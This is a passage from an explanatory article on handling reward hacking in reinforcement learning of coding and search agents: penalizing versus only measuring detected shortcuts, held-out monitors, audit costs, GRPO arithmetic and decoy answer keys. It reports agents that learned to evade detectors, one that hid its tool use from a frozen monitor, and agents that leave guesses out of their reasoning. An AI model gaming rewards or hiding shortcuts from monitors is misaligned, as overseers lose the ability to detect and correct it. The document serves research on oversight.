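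The same risk applies to search agents. A developer might penalize an agent for naming an answer in its reasoning before any retrieved page contains it. The agent could stop guessing, or keep guessing but leave the name out of its reasoning. Either change would reduce the penalty.

### Penalize, or only measure?

The argument for penalizing detected shortcuts is that training otherwise rewards them. In Zhang and colleagues' early coding run, more than two fifths of the successful rollouts that training could reinforce relied on exposed solutions. If a developer only counted such rollouts, training would make the problem worse. Well-designed penalties can also work. Wong and colleagues tried improved detectors in two other settings, medical chat and biography writing, and some reduced reward hacking to its level before training. In the Insider Lookup experiment, training the monitor along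 with the agent eliminated the shortcut.

The argument for using a detector only to measure shortcuts is that penalising what it flags can teach the agent to evade it. The agent may then take shortcuts that the developer can no longer detect. The Google run supports this argument, as does the Insider Lookup experiment, in which one agent hid its use of the tool more often under a frozen monitor. Penalising only the agent's actions, and not its written reasoning, reduces this risk but does not remove it. The models that Wong and colleagues trained wrote no reasoning and still learned to evade detectors that examined their answers.

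Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That seems right, because written reasoning is useful for auditing, and a model can easily change it without changing its behaviour. To penalize shortcuts in a model's actions, a developer can use one detector during training and keep another out of training to check the results. The second must differ enough from the first that it doesn't make the same mistakes. For example, if the first checks queries and page addresses, the second could delete the suspected page and test whether the model still gives the same answer.

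When a detector finds a shortcut, repairing the environment is usually better than penalizing the agent. Deleting an answer key removes its benefit in every rollout, including those the detector would have missed. Penalties are more useful for shortcuts that no repair can remove, such as guessing first and searching only to confirm the guess.

If a developer abandons runs with many flags and keeps the others, even a detector used only for measurement creates some selection for models that it flags less often. But choosing among a few runs selects much more weakly than updating a model on thousands of penalized rollouts. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

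### The costs

Grading took 12.7% of the reinforcement learning budget for Xiaomi's larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. That figure includes other grading, such as comparisons of code quality, so auditing for shortcuts cost less. Search rollouts would also be expensive to audit, since an auditor has to read the retrieved pages as well as the agent's own text. DR Tulu 2's longest rollouts were about as long as the average rollout in Xiaomi's training.

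Auditing only a sample of rollouts takes less work but requires much heavier penalties. If a developer audits one rollout in ten and catches 80% of the shortcuts in that sample, the overall detection rate is 8%. If shortcuts succeed 95% of the time and honest searches 30%, the penalty would have to be about 7.2 times the reward for success to remove the incentive.

A penalty that large distorts the advantages of the other attempts in the group. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times, with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one detected shortcut. Standard GRPO assigns the attempts these advantages:

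| Reward for the detected shortcut | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| −7.2 | +0.66 | +0.26 | −2.61 |

In the last row, training reinforces the wrong answers because the penalty has pulled the group's mean reward below zero. Wong and colleagues also warn that if penalties are frequent or large, the detector dominates the reward and encourages evasion.

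False alarms are another drawback of using detectors, especially when shortcuts are rare. If 1% of 25,000 rollouts use a shortcut, a detector that catches 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts will flag 200 shortcuts and about 1,240 honest rollouts, so 86% of its flags are wrong. In many of these false alarms, the agent could simply have found a good source on its first query. Penalizing those rollouts would teach it to search less efficiently.

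False alarms can also make declining to answer more rewarding than honest research. If research succeeds 5% of the time and the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a penalty of 1 brings the average reward for honest research slightly below zero. The agent would then do better by declining, if declining earns zero and is never flagged. Requiring an auditor to confirm each flag before the penalty applies reduces this problem but takes more computation. Xiaomi's grader and the quotation check in the Insider Lookup remedy both do this.

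Discarding suspicious rollouts avoids penalizing honest ones but wastes the computation that produced them. If the detector above flags rollouts independently, 61% of groups of 16 will contain at least one flag. Discarding every such group would lose most of the training data, so it is better to correct or remove individual rollouts. But discarding a whole attempt is sometimes unavoidable. In the Alibaba protocol, a failed clean-up invalidates the attempt because the developer can't know what the agent was able to read.

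Restrictions also narrow the training environment. Coding agents can often work without network access if the developer stores the software packages they need, but search agents need a collection of material to search. Offline training and strict filters both limit what they can find. An agent that never encounters an answer key in training also gets no practice in ignoring one.

One possible compromise is to keep a few decoy answer keys in the corpus. Because the developer knows their addresses, a program can detect every visit with little compute, and an auditor needs to read only the rollouts in which the agent opened a decoy. The agent might learn to avoid answer keys in general, or it might learn to recognize the decoys and keep using other leaks. To tell which it learned, the developer would need a second set of decoys that never affects the reward.
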